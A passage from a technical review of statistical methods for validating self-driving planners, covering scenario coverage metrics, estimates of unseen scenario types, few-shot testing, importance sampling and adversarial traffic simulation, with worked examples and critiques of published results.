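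Mondelli and colleagues reduce behaviour to a goal position for each simulated car. A traffic simulator trained on recorded driving then determines how the car gets there and how it reacts on the way. Because two coordinates replace a long sequence of actions, searching for dangerous goals becomes practical. However, the simulator produces only the ways of reaching a goal that are likely under its learned model. As Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot cover drunk, distracted or panicking drivers, and such simulators are poor at producing behaviour unlike their training data.

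### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of a defined scenario space that a test set represents, by a stated measure. A percentage requires a finite total, so engineers usually calculate coverage over scenario categories instead of concrete scenarios.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose several such measures and try them on highD. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the ego vehicle in turn and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Only 2,992 were cut-ins. One of their measures pairs every category with every tag from a list, such as "truck" or "rear left lane", and averages over the $K$ resulting pairs how nearly each has enough examples:

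$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\left(1, \frac{N_k}{n}\right)$$

$N_k$ is the number of scenarios in pair $k$, and $n$ is the number of examples the engineer wants for each pair. With 18 tags, highD reaches 100% for $n = 10$. In the rarest pair, which has 12 examples, the ego vehicle changes lane in front of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moves to the right.

A second measure, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, came to about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle matched any of the ten categories. De Gelder and colleagues found that adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. This would add no dangerous situations to the database. They also point out that two categories as broad as "driving on a motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" could reach 100%. Wrongly detected scenarios raise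 the score too.

Companies have no agreed target for scenario coverage. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine experts from nine companies and found that practitioners still lack a reliable way to tell when their scenarios are sufficient. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing end-to-end driving systems, includes only one study on completeness. Practitioners considered it highly relevant, but defining a coverage target remained a problem. In Europe, the SUNRISE project has built a common interface for scenario databases, and its successor SYNERGIES is developing measures of coverage and representativeness, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). Pooling databases helps most when they come from different roads and countries, because more recordings of the same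 motorway would mainly add familiar types of scenario.

### How many recordings it takes to see every type

The coupon-collector problem asks how many packets a child has to buy to complete a set of cards. If there are $N$ equally likely cards and the child has $k$ of them, the next packet contains a new one with probability $(N-k)/N$, so the average wait is $N/(N-k)$ packets. The total is

$$E = N\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

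For 1,000 equally likely types of scenario, this gives about 7,500 recordings, including an average of 1,000 to find the last missing type. Real types differ widely in probability. A type with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ recordings on average to appear. About $3/p$ recordings give a 95% chance of seeing it, by the same calculation as the zero-failure bound for crashes.

Hauer and colleagues use this idea to decide when to stop collecting data. They add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability to the known types, then simulate random draws until every type has appeared. If the database already holds more scenarios than 95% of these simulations needed, and no new type has turned up, they treat the list as complete down to that probability. Roßberg and colleagues applied the same test to their clusters:

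| Frequency of the imaginary type | 45 types (Hauer) | 64 clusters (Roßberg) | 128 clusters | 253 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,001 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,312 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 333,595 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types has little effect on how many draws are needed. Roßberg and colleagues describe their own result as a contradiction, since the number of draws needed rose almost tenfold between 64 and 253 clusters. The two results are compatible because the rarest type determines the number in both. Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 training scenes, so a cluster with a single scene has an estimated frequency of about 1 in 10,000, and seeing it with 95% certainty takes about 29,500 draws. The number needed for 128 clusters is almost exactly the same, which suggests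 that at least one of those clusters contains just one scene.

Whether a dataset is large enough therefore depends on how many clusters the engineer divides it into. The 9,841 scenes are more than enough for 64 clusters at a frequency of 1 in 1,000, but less than a third of what 253 clusters require. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that no reliable way to choose the number of clusters exists yet. They also balanced their data so that lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes appear about equally often. Lane changes are much rarer on real motorways, so their scene counts do not show how much ordinary driving an engineer would have to record.

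Hauer and colleagues overinterpret their result. For a database of 50,000 scenarios, they state a 99% probability that every scenario type with a frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 has been discovered. Their calculation gives the chance that a particular type that common would have appeared, not the chance that all of them would have. If there were 100 additional types, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the chance that 50,000 random scenarios would miss at least one is about 49%.

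The calculation also assumes that scenes are drawn independently from the traffic the vehicle will meet. Successive scenes from one traffic jam are not independent, and Hauer and colleagues note that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains.

### Estimating the probability of the unseen

The Good-Turing estimate doesn't require the engineer to guess how rare an undiscovered type might be. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. As *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) sets out, it estimates the total probability of everything missing from a sample as the number of types seen exactly once, $n_1$, divided by the sample size $n$:

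$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{n_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose we remove one recording at random from the sample. Its type is new to the remaining recordings only if that type occurred once, which has probability $n_1/n$. If 20 types occur exactly once among 50,000 recordings, the estimate is 0.0004, so about one future scenario in 2,500 will be of a type that the database lacks.

Even a share this small matters, because crashes are rarer still. If a car meets one scenario per mile, it will meet 400 of an unseen type in a million miles. Human drivers in the insurers' comparison had about four police-reportable crashes over that distance, so a planner that crashed in 1% of the unseen cases would match the human crash rate from those cases alone.

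A single example of a type is also poor evidence that the planner can handle that type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types with fewer than a required number of examples, although it applies it to sensing rather than driving. Both versions need a classification that allows new types. Roßberg and colleagues' network assigns every scene to the nearest existing cluster, so it would put an unprecedented manoeuvre in a familiar cluster.

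### Few-shot testing, step by step

Testers with a complete list of scenario types must still choose which concrete scenarios to run. A government body or independent test centre may have time for only a few dozen tests of each vehicle. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for cases where fewer than 100 tests are possible. It selects a fixed set of scenarios and estimates the planner's crash rate from the results.

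The crash rate is an average over the naturalistic distribution, where $p(x)$ is the frequency of scenario $x$ and $P(\text{crash} \mid x)$ is the planner's crash probability in it:

$$\mu = \sum_x P(\text{crash} \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The method estimates this sum from $n$ tests as follows:

1. The engineer simulates several surrogate planners throughout the scenario space, so the true crash rate of each is known. Li and colleagues used four versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, from cautious to aggressive.
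2. For any candidate set of tests $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the algorithm assigns every scenario in the space to the most similar test. In this first version of the method, similarity means a short distance between the scenarios' parameters.
3. Each test receives a weight $w_i$ equal to the total real-world frequency of the scenarios assigned to it. The weights add up to 1.
4. The algorithm estimates each surrogate's crash rate from the $n$ tests alone and compares it with the known value. It then adjusts the tests by gradient descent to make the largest of these errors as small as possible.
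5. The engineer runs the chosen tests on the real planner and calculates $\hat\mu = \sum_i w_i\, P(\text{crash} \mid x_i)$.

Suppose that five tests have weights of 0.990, 0.006, 0.002, 0.0012 and 0.0008. The first represents the many harmless cut-ins, and the others represent progressively rarer and tighter ones. If the planner crashes only in the last two, its estimated crash rate is 0.002.

The largest remaining error among the surrogates, $E_{\max}$, also serves as an error bound. It holds for each surrogate and for any mixture of them, meaning a planner whose crash probability in every scenario is the same weighted average of theirs. For other planners, two terms have to be added:

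$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \le E_{\max} + |\hat\mu_\Delta| + |\mu_\Delta|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the real planner's crash probabilities and those of a mixture. This difference contributes $\hat\mu_\Delta$ to the estimate and $\mu_\Delta$ to the true crash rate. The choice of tests can reduce $\hat\mu_\Delta$ but cannot change $\mu_\Delta$, and neither is known before testing. Li and colleagues try to limit $\hat\mu_\Delta$ by penalising tests whose results differ from those of the scenarios they represent.

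*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a second version, which replaces distance with a similarity that a neural network learns from the surrogates' results. Scenarios with very different parameters can then count as similar because the surrogates perform alike in them. This version also divides each scenario's frequency among several tests instead of assigning it all to one.

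### How accurate the estimates were

Both papers use a cut-in with two parameters, the gap and the speed difference at the moment of the lane change. The planners under test are further versions of the Intelligent Driver Model. The first paper compared the distance-based method with natural sampling, which draws scenarios at their real frequency, and with uniform sampling, which spreads them evenly over the space. It repeated each method 100 times:

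| Average error in the crash rate | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling | 0.0107 | 0.0086 | 0.0061 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.0037 | 0.0028 | 0.0017 |
| Few-shot, distance-based | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

Natural sampling does so badly because nearly every set of five tests contains no crash and gives an estimate of zero, while a rare set with one crash gives 20%. The paper gives the planner's true crash rate as 0.0003, which would make even the few-shot errors about three times the true rate. This is probably a misprint for 0.003, because the second paper reports almost the same errors for the distance-based method on a planner with a crash rate of 0.00297. If so, the few-shot errors are between 28% and 37% of the true rate.

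The second paper tested three planners and repeated each sampled method 1,000 times. With ten tests, the average errors as a share of the true crash rate were:

| True crash rate | Natural sampling | Uniform sampling | Few-shot, distance-based | Few-shot, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00297 | 194% | 97% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.00142 | 197% | 100% | 40% | 27% |
| 0.00066 | 199% | 116% | 75% | 31% |

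An estimate of zero, made without running any tests, would have an error of 100%, so ten uniformly spread tests are practically worthless here. For the first planner, natural sampling would need about 5,000 tests to match the 20% error that the learned method achieves with ten. The learned method's average error ranged from 24% to 42% with five tests and from 13% to 23% with 20.

An agency would use only one test set, so the method's unlucky runs matter too. With ten tests, the learned method's error exceeded 36% for the first planner in one run in a hundred, and about 60% for the other two. This is accurate enough to separate the first planner from the third, whose crash rates differ by a factor of more than four, but not to rank two planners whose rates differ by a quarter.

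Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The error for the first planner was 50% when they used the learned similarity but chose the tests at random. Optimising the choice of tests reduced it to 19%. The penalty for unrepresentative tests left the average error almost unchanged but reduced the largest errors, most clearly for the third planner, where they fell from 79% to 60%.

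### Where the error bound fails

For a set of ten tests, Li and colleagues calculated an ideal error bound of 0.000149. They checked it on 1,000 mixtures of the surrogates, and every error stayed within it. But when the method relied fully on the surrogates, the three planners in the main experiment had average errors of 0.00056, 0.00039 and 0.00021, all above the bound. These planners were outside the set for which the bound holds, even though they were the same kind of driver model as the surrogates.

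Among planners that always react in the same way, the ideal bound covers only those that crash in exactly the same scenarios as one of the four surrogates. Each test in these experiments either ends in a crash or does not, so a surrogate's crash probability in any scenario is 0 or 1. An equal mixture of a cautious and an aggressive surrogate has a crash probability of 0.5 wherever only the aggressive one crashes. A planner that always reacts in the same way cannot match that mixture, because its own crash probability in each scenario is also 0 or 1.

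The estimate assumes that each test has the same outcome as the scenarios it represents, but near a crash boundary a tiny change can reverse the outcome. In the 20-metre cut-in, the planner that brakes at 6 m/s² has 0.6 metres to spare if the joining car brakes at 3.3 m/s², but crashes if that car brakes at 3.4 m/s². If a test at 3.3 m/s² represents everything from 3.0 to 3.6 m/s², the estimate wrongly counts scenarios at 3.4 m/s² and above as safe. Few-shot testing reduces this error by placing many tests near the surrogates' crash boundaries, which works if the real planner's boundary lies close to theirs.

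Scoring runs by minimum distance instead of crashes would make the results change more smoothly, but not everywhere. PDM-Closed chooses among 15 candidate trajectories, and a slightly smaller gap can make it switch to a different one. A reactive driver can also switch from merging behind the ego vehicle to merging in front.

Surrogates are least helpful when a planner has an unfamiliar kind of fault. Suppose a learned planner handles every tight cut-in well but, because of a flaw in its training, accelerates into cars that join about 40 metres ahead at nearly its own speed. If one cut-in in 1,000 is like this, the fault adds 0.001 to the crash rate, which is more than the third planner's total crash rate above. All the surrogates handle these cut-ins safely, so the method places few tests there. The fault doesn't affect the estimate if no test includes such a cut-in, but a single test that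 does can push the estimate towards 100% because its result has a large weight.

An engineer could respond to such surprises by choosing each test after seeing the previous results. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) does this by using one system's results to guide the search for failures in another, and its applications include nuPlan. Li and colleagues object that a few dozen results contain too little information for this to help much. A fixed set also lets an agency compare all planners on the same tests, although Hauer and colleagues' lane-change example shows that the same settings do not always test the same ability. Importance sampling does not rely on surrogates for the final estimate, but it needs more tests.

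Neither experiment shows how few-shot testing would perform in interactive scenarios. In the first, the other car keeps a constant speed after cutting in. In both, two parameters describe the whole scenario, so it is easy to sum the surrogates' results over the entire space, as the method requires. If the other driver chose among 15 actions each second for 8 seconds, covering that space would take 2.6 billion simulations per surrogate for each starting position.

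## Estimating a crash rate from tests that oversample danger

An engineer can get a sound estimate of a planner's crash rate by testing it on scenarios drawn at random from the naturalistic distribution. The tests do not have to cover every possible behaviour, however many there are, and they need no surrogate planners. The more rarely the planner crashes, the more tests are needed. Importance sampling reduces that number by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic and giving each result a correspondingly smaller weight.

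### What random sampling costs

Suppose a planner crashes with probability $p$ in a random encounter. The engineer runs $n$ tests and divides the number of crashes by $n$. This estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the error should be at most a fraction $\beta$ of $p$, then

$$z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \beta p \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{z^2(1-p)}{\beta^2 p}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a crash probability of one in a million and an error of 20%, $n$ is 96 million. Those tests would contain about 96 crashes, the same number of events that Kalra and Paddock needed to estimate a death rate to within 20%. A planner that is ten times safer needs ten times as many tests. The zero-failure bound would take only 3 million, but it gives no estimate.

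The simulator's speed determines whether 96 million tests are too many. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) needed 141 million random tests for one planner. Each test covered 400 metres of motorway, and together they took about 65 hours on 500 processor cores. A simulator that also renders camera images is far slower, and nobody could run that many tests with a real car on a track.

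### How the weights work

Let $f(x)$ be the frequency of scenario $x$ in traffic and $q(x)$ its frequency in the tests. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the planner crashes in that scenario and 0 if it does not. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the crash rate unchanged:

$$p = \sum_x I(x)\, f(x) = \sum_x I(x)\, \frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)$$

The second sum is an average over tests drawn from $q$, in which each crash counts as $w(x) = f(x)/q(x)$. The estimate is therefore

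$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\, w(x_i)$$

If a scenario is 100 times more common in the tests than in traffic, a crash in it counts as one hundredth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the test distribution $q$ gives nonzero probability to every real scenario in which the planner can crash.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, set out this calculation for automated vehicles and derived the number of tests it takes:

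$$n \ge \frac{z^2}{\beta^2}\left(\frac{E_q[I\,w^2]}{p^2} - 1\right)$$

The ideal $q$ would contain only scenarios that end in a crash, in proportion to their real frequency. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single test would give the exact answer. But constructing this distribution would require already knowing $p$, so practical methods only approximate it.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the planner crashes in 2% of those encounters and never otherwise. The crash rate is $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and random sampling would take about 48 million tests to estimate it. The engineer instead makes the car brake hard in half the tests. Each crash now has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and one test in 100 ends in a crash. $E_q[I\,w^2]$ is 0.01 × 0.0002², which is 100 times $p^2$, so about 9,500 tests are enough. They should produce about 95 crashes, and 95 ×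 0.0002 / 9,500 gives the correct rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

The engineer still needs nearly as many crashes as before. They now occur once in 100 tests instead of once in 500,000.

### A danger the engineer did not suspect

A type of cut-in that the engineer has not thought of could also cause crashes. If it has a probability of $10^{-5}$ and causes a crash 30% of the time, it raises the true crash rate from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$. This cut-in can occur in the half of the tests without forced braking, which follows real frequencies, but those 4,750 tests contain an average of only 0.05 such cut-ins, so there is about a 95% chance that none occurs. In that case, the engineer reports $2 \times 10^{-6}$ with an apparent error of 20%, although the true rate is two and a half times as high.

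In about 1.4% of repetitions, the planner crashes in such a cut-in, and the crash's weight of 2 raises the estimate to about $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$, or 42 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased because these few high estimates and the many low ones average to the true rate, but the engineer sees only one estimate.

| How the engineer divides the tests | Tests needed for 20% error |
|---|---|
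| All at real frequencies | 19 million |
| Half with hard braking, half at real frequencies | 23 million |
| A quarter with hard braking, a quarter with the cut-in, half at real frequencies | 3,400 |

With the second division, importance sampling is worse than plain random sampling, but a typical run of 9,500 tests would not reveal this. The problem is easy to fix once the engineer knows about the cut-in. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that producing more crashes does not by itself make an estimate better than one from random sampling.

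### Learning from earlier crashes

Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find a good sampling distribution automatically. They started from 403,581 lane changes recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and kept about 174,000 in which the car behind was closing in on the car joining its lane. They described each lane change by the joining car's speed, the gap and the time to collision, and modelled the reciprocals of the last two so that dangerous cases form the tail of those two distributions. The ego vehicle had adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake modelled on the one in a 2011 Volvo V60.

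The search for crashes works as follows:

1. The engineer simulates a batch of lane changes from a trial distribution. Zhao and colleagues used 500 per batch.
2. The algorithm keeps those that ended in a crash and calculates their weights.
3. It adjusts the trial distribution to fit the weighted crashes as closely as possible. For the reciprocal of time to collision, which has an exponential distribution, the new mean is simply the weighted average among the crashes.
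4. The engineer repeats these steps until the distribution settles, and then uses it for the final estimate.

If the first batch of tests produces no crashes, the algorithm has nothing to fit. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual solution: start with a milder event than a crash, then make the definition stricter with each batch.

For crashes, the search made short times to collision more common and left the gaps almost unchanged, because time to collision triggers the emergency brake. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the rate of conflicts, in which the ego vehicle comes within about 30 feet of the joining car's rear. For conflicts, the search mainly shortened the gaps.

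They report that importance sampling reduced the necessary driving distance by a factor of 2,770 for conflicts, 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for moderate-to-fatal injuries. Much of this reduction comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes. A car drives 7.64 miles on average between such lane changes, while each simulation covers less than a tenth of a mile. For conflicts, the number of simulated lane changes fell by a factor of only 16, from 5,900 to 364. The estimates had a confidence level of 80%. At 95%, more than twice as many tests would be needed, with or without importance sampling.

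### Scenario libraries

The cross-entropy method needs many crashes of the particular planner before the final tests begin. A scenario library avoids this by using a surrogate planner to decide in advance which scenarios matter. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, rank each scenario by its criticality:

$$V(x) = P(\text{surrogate crashes} \mid x)\, f(x)$$

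A scenario scores highly only if it is both dangerous and reasonably common. A meteor hitting the car is extremely dangerous but so rare that it hardly affects the crash rate. An optimisation algorithm searches for critical scenarios from many starting points, and a second algorithm adds neighbouring critical scenarios until it has mapped each dangerous region.

The engineer draws most tests from this library, choosing each scenario with probability proportional to its criticality. With a small probability $\epsilon$, the engineer instead picks a scenario outside the library, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the real planner crashes where the surrogate does not. Feng and colleagues prove that the estimate would have no random error if the library contained every scenario in which the planner can crash and the planner's crash probability were always the same multiple of the surrogate's,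 but no real planner meets that condition exactly.

An unsuitable surrogate therefore increases the number of tests needed here, rather than biasing the estimate as it can in few-shot testing. The cut-in example shows that needing more tests can be as serious a problem as bias, because an engineer who underestimates the necessary number will stop too early.

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, tried scenario libraries for cut-ins, motorway exits and car-following. They report that the libraries matched the accuracy of road driving with several orders of magnitude fewer tests.

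### Why long scenarios make the weights unstable

In a cut-in with two or three parameters, the weight of a test is the frequency of its parameter values in real traffic divided by their frequency in the tests. If several drivers make a new decision every second, each decision has its own ratio, and the weight of the whole test is the product of these ratios.

Suppose each ratio is either 1.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, so that it averages 1. After eight decisions, a typical weight is about 0.85. After the 600 decisions that ten cars make in a minute, it is about 0.000005. The average weight is still 1, so a tiny number of tests must have enormous weights. Unless the sample includes one of them, the estimate will be far too low.

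Feng and colleagues give a general lower limit in their 2021 study. For a single test,

$$\sigma^2 \ge p^2\left(e^{D_{KL}(q^*\|q)} - 1\right)$$

where $q^*$ is the ideal sampling distribution and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from it. If the decisions are independent and $q$ is slightly wrong for each, the divergence grows in proportion to the number of cars times the number of time steps. The variance then grows exponentially. This is why most of the early experiments involved one other car and lasted only a few seconds.

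### Adversarial moves in natural traffic

Feng and colleagues' solution in 2021 was to leave almost all decisions natural. A natural decision has the same frequency in the tests as in traffic, so its ratio is exactly 1 and adds nothing to the instability. Each second, the simulator does the following:

1. It looks up how likely each nearby car is to take each of 33 actions: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking.
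2. It multiplies each of these probabilities by the chance that the action would lead to a crash with a surrogate planner.
3. If at least one action is dangerous, it selects the car with the highest total. It draws that car's action from a mixture of the natural probabilities, with share $\epsilon$, and the dangerous actions, with share $1-\epsilon$.
4. All the other cars act naturally.

Suppose a car has a 0.0001 chance of cutting in at this moment, and this is its only dangerous action. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, it cuts in about half the time, and the test's weight is multiplied by 0.0002 if it does and by 2 if it does not. This factor can never exceed $1/\epsilon$ for a single decision, but the factors from several dangerous moments in the same test can still multiply to a large weight.

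The simulator changed fewer than 2% of the nearby cars' actions. Feng and colleagues tested two planners, one based on the Intelligent Driver Model and one that learned by trial and error. The first needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, and the second needed 23,200 instead of 141 million. The surrogate was also based on the Intelligent Driver Model, yet the reduction was larger for the learned planner, so the size of the reduction does not depend only on how closely a planner resembles the surrogate.

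The number of tests needed also varied between experiments. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times for each of three values of $\epsilon$, testing the learned planner took an average of 2,270 to 9,400 tests, depending on $\epsilon$, well below the 23,200 in the main experiment. They stopped each run once the observed results were consistent enough, which probably adds to the variation because results look consistent until a crash with a large weight occurs.

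They also show that the new method's variance has two parts. The first depends only on the decisions that the simulator changes, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the total number of cars and time steps. The second comes from crashes that depend on decisions the simulator leaves unchanged. If the surrogate handles a cut-in safely but the real planner does not, the simulator leaves that cut-in at its natural frequency, and the engineer faces the same problem as in the example with the unsuspected danger.

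"Unbiased" here means that the tests give the same average result as the simulated natural traffic. Feng and colleagues built that traffic from recordings of motorway driving in daylight on dry roads. Its cars choose their actions independently and never brake harder than 4 m/s². An emergency stop at 8 m/s² has zero probability in this model, so no weighting can make the crash rate include crashes caused by such a stop.

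### Training on the dangerous moments

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a neural network to set how often the selected car makes its dangerous move. The network learns by trial and error in the simulator, with a reward that penalises crashes that carry large weights, because these make the estimate unstable.

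Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task, in which a network controlled eight cars and was trained to cause as many crashes as possible. Almost all of its training data was harmless driving. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the time steps in which no available action could noticeably change the risk, which were 99.3% of the total, and joined the rest as if they were consecutive. The network then learned to cause more crashes.

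Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), put the reason into a theorem. A neural network learns by following a gradient, the direction in which to change its parameters, and it estimates this direction by averaging over a batch of data. Let $Y$ be the gradient from one data point, $B$ the safety-critical data and $A$ the rest. The theorem compares an average over all the data with one that counts every gradient from $A$ as zero. It has two conditions:

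- The ordinary data contribute nothing on average: $E[Y \cdot 1_A] = 0$.
- The squared gradients are as large on average in the critical data as in the data overall: $E[Y_k^2 \cdot 1_B] = E[Y_k^2]\,P(B)$ for each component $k$.

Under the first condition, both averages point in the same direction, and the one without the ordinary data has no more variance than the other. With the second condition as well,

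$$\text{Var}(\text{all data}) \ge 10^{r}\;\text{Var}(\text{critical data only}), \qquad r = -\log_{10} P(B)$$

If 0.7% of the time steps are critical, as in the experiment, ignoring the others reduces the variance by a factor of at least 143.

Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity $r$ as a logarithm, so data that are ten times rarer raise the variance by only a factor of ten. The number of tests needed in plain random sampling grows at the same rate.

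The second condition is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly in practice. The first condition matters more for testing, because it requires the engineer to recognise every situation from which the network could learn. If a planner has a fault in situations that look harmless, the filter removes the data that would expose it. The theorem concerns noise in training, not the number of tests needed to estimate a crash rate, and it does not supply any additional dangerous data.

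Feng and colleagues found that training can also go wrong if the network collects its own data, because it can reduce the penalty by no longer producing crashes that have large weights. In their experiment, this made the estimated crash rates too low. They solved the problem by collecting the data with a fixed rule that gives the dangerous move a probability of 1%. The resulting crash rate matched that of 234 million random tests, a check that is impractical for engineers who need importance sampling.

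### Tests with a real car

Feng and colleagues then tested a Lincoln MKZ with the open-source driving software Autoware on two tracks in Michigan. The car drove on the real track among simulated traffic, so a crash did no damage. It received the other cars' positions by radio, and the simulator received its position in return. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one.

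| Test | Random tests | With importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 2021: driver-model planner | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500-fold |
| Feng and colleagues, 2021: learned planner | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,100-fold |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023: two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023: three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
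| Feng and colleagues, 2023: German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023: real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023: real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

All these tests had an error of 30% at 90% confidence. Random sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision, compared with 96 for the stricter standard used earlier.

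The reductions on the tracks are not comparable with the others because Feng and colleagues used simpler traffic there, based on randomised versions of two standard driver models. With the full traffic model, the track tests would have taken about 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The crash rates from the tracks therefore apply to that simpler traffic, not to Michigan's roads. A run of 156 tests could also miss a type of danger that the network has not learned to produce.

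### What a certificate guarantees

Arief and colleagues give a simple example of how an estimate can be wrong without any warning. A quantity follows a standard normal distribution, and a failure occurs when it is above 4 or below −4. Each side has a probability of about 0.00003. If an engineer knows only about the upper side and centres the tests on 4, a test has almost no chance of falling below −4, so the estimate settles at half the true value. The results still agree well with each other, and running more tests makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

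The same happened in their two-dimensional experiment, where failures could arise in two separate regions. A simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one region and gave an estimate of about half the true probability, yet its stated relative error was below 5% in most cases. A version that could represent two regions did well.

Their own method, Deep-PrAE, is meant to prevent such underestimates. It relies on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity: if a scenario ends in a crash, every scenario that is at least as extreme in all respects does too. A safe test then shows that all milder scenarios are safe as well. The method has two stages:

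1. The engineer runs a first batch of tests, and a neural network learns to separate safe scenarios from crashes. The algorithm then adjusts the network's threshold until it classifies a scenario as safe only if a safe test proves it. Everything else counts as a possible crash, so the estimated danger zone is too large, if anything.
2. An optimisation algorithm finds the dominating points of this zone, which are roughly the most likely failure in each part of it. The engineer samples around all of them and estimates the probability of the whole zone.

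The certificate is an upper bound on the crash rate. With a chosen confidence, the estimate does not fall below the true crash rate $p$ by more than a chosen fraction. The number of tests required grows only with a power of $\log(1/p)$, whereas the number required by random sampling grows with $1/p$. If the neural network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid.

Arief and colleagues applied Deep-PrAE to a car following a lead car that changes its acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute. Random sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. In one setting, Deep-PrAE needed 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to assess whether the crash probability was below $10^{-8}$. The researchers estimate that random sampling would take 3.7 months.

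The guarantee depends on the assumption, which holds for a planner that always brakes in the same way, because a smaller gap or harder braking by the joining car is always worse. It fails for the learned planner in the few-shot example, which handles tight cut-ins but accelerates into cars that join 40 metres ahead. A safe test at 20 metres would wrongly count as proof that 40 metres is safe, so the upper bound could be too low. The theory also requires random inputs with a known distribution, in this case a normal one, which real drivers' braking may not follow.

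### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes an approval test that uses the 2021 method to estimate crash rates, again with one challenging car at a time while the others behave naturally.

The same weighting could make road tests more efficient. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce test mileage, discusses a proposal to weight stretches of road by how critical they are, and suggests that importance sampling could quantify the benefit. If a stretch accounts for 1% of normal driving but 20% of the test miles, an incident there would count as one twentieth of an incident.

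Both applications still depend on a realistic traffic model, because weights can correct for deliberate oversampling only if the frequencies in the underlying model are right. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous traffic distort how drivers behave, how vehicles move and how often situations occur. Its simulator, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

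Progress on long sequences of decisions has come from outside driving research. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often an AI agent's own random choices lead to a rare event. They alter the parameters of the agent's model to make the event more common, keeping the change small so that the estimate stays stable. They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$. Learned traffic simulators also generate behaviour one step at a time, so the method might work for them too, but the experiments did not include vehicles.

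Most of the planners in the earlier studies were simple driver models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two learning-based methods to a commercial self-driving lorry system. In the test, a car cuts in on a motorway while random errors distort the lorry's estimate of its position. Both methods found failures where random sampling found none. Developers can investigate these failures before knowing how often they would happen.

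## Searching for behaviour that makes a planner fail

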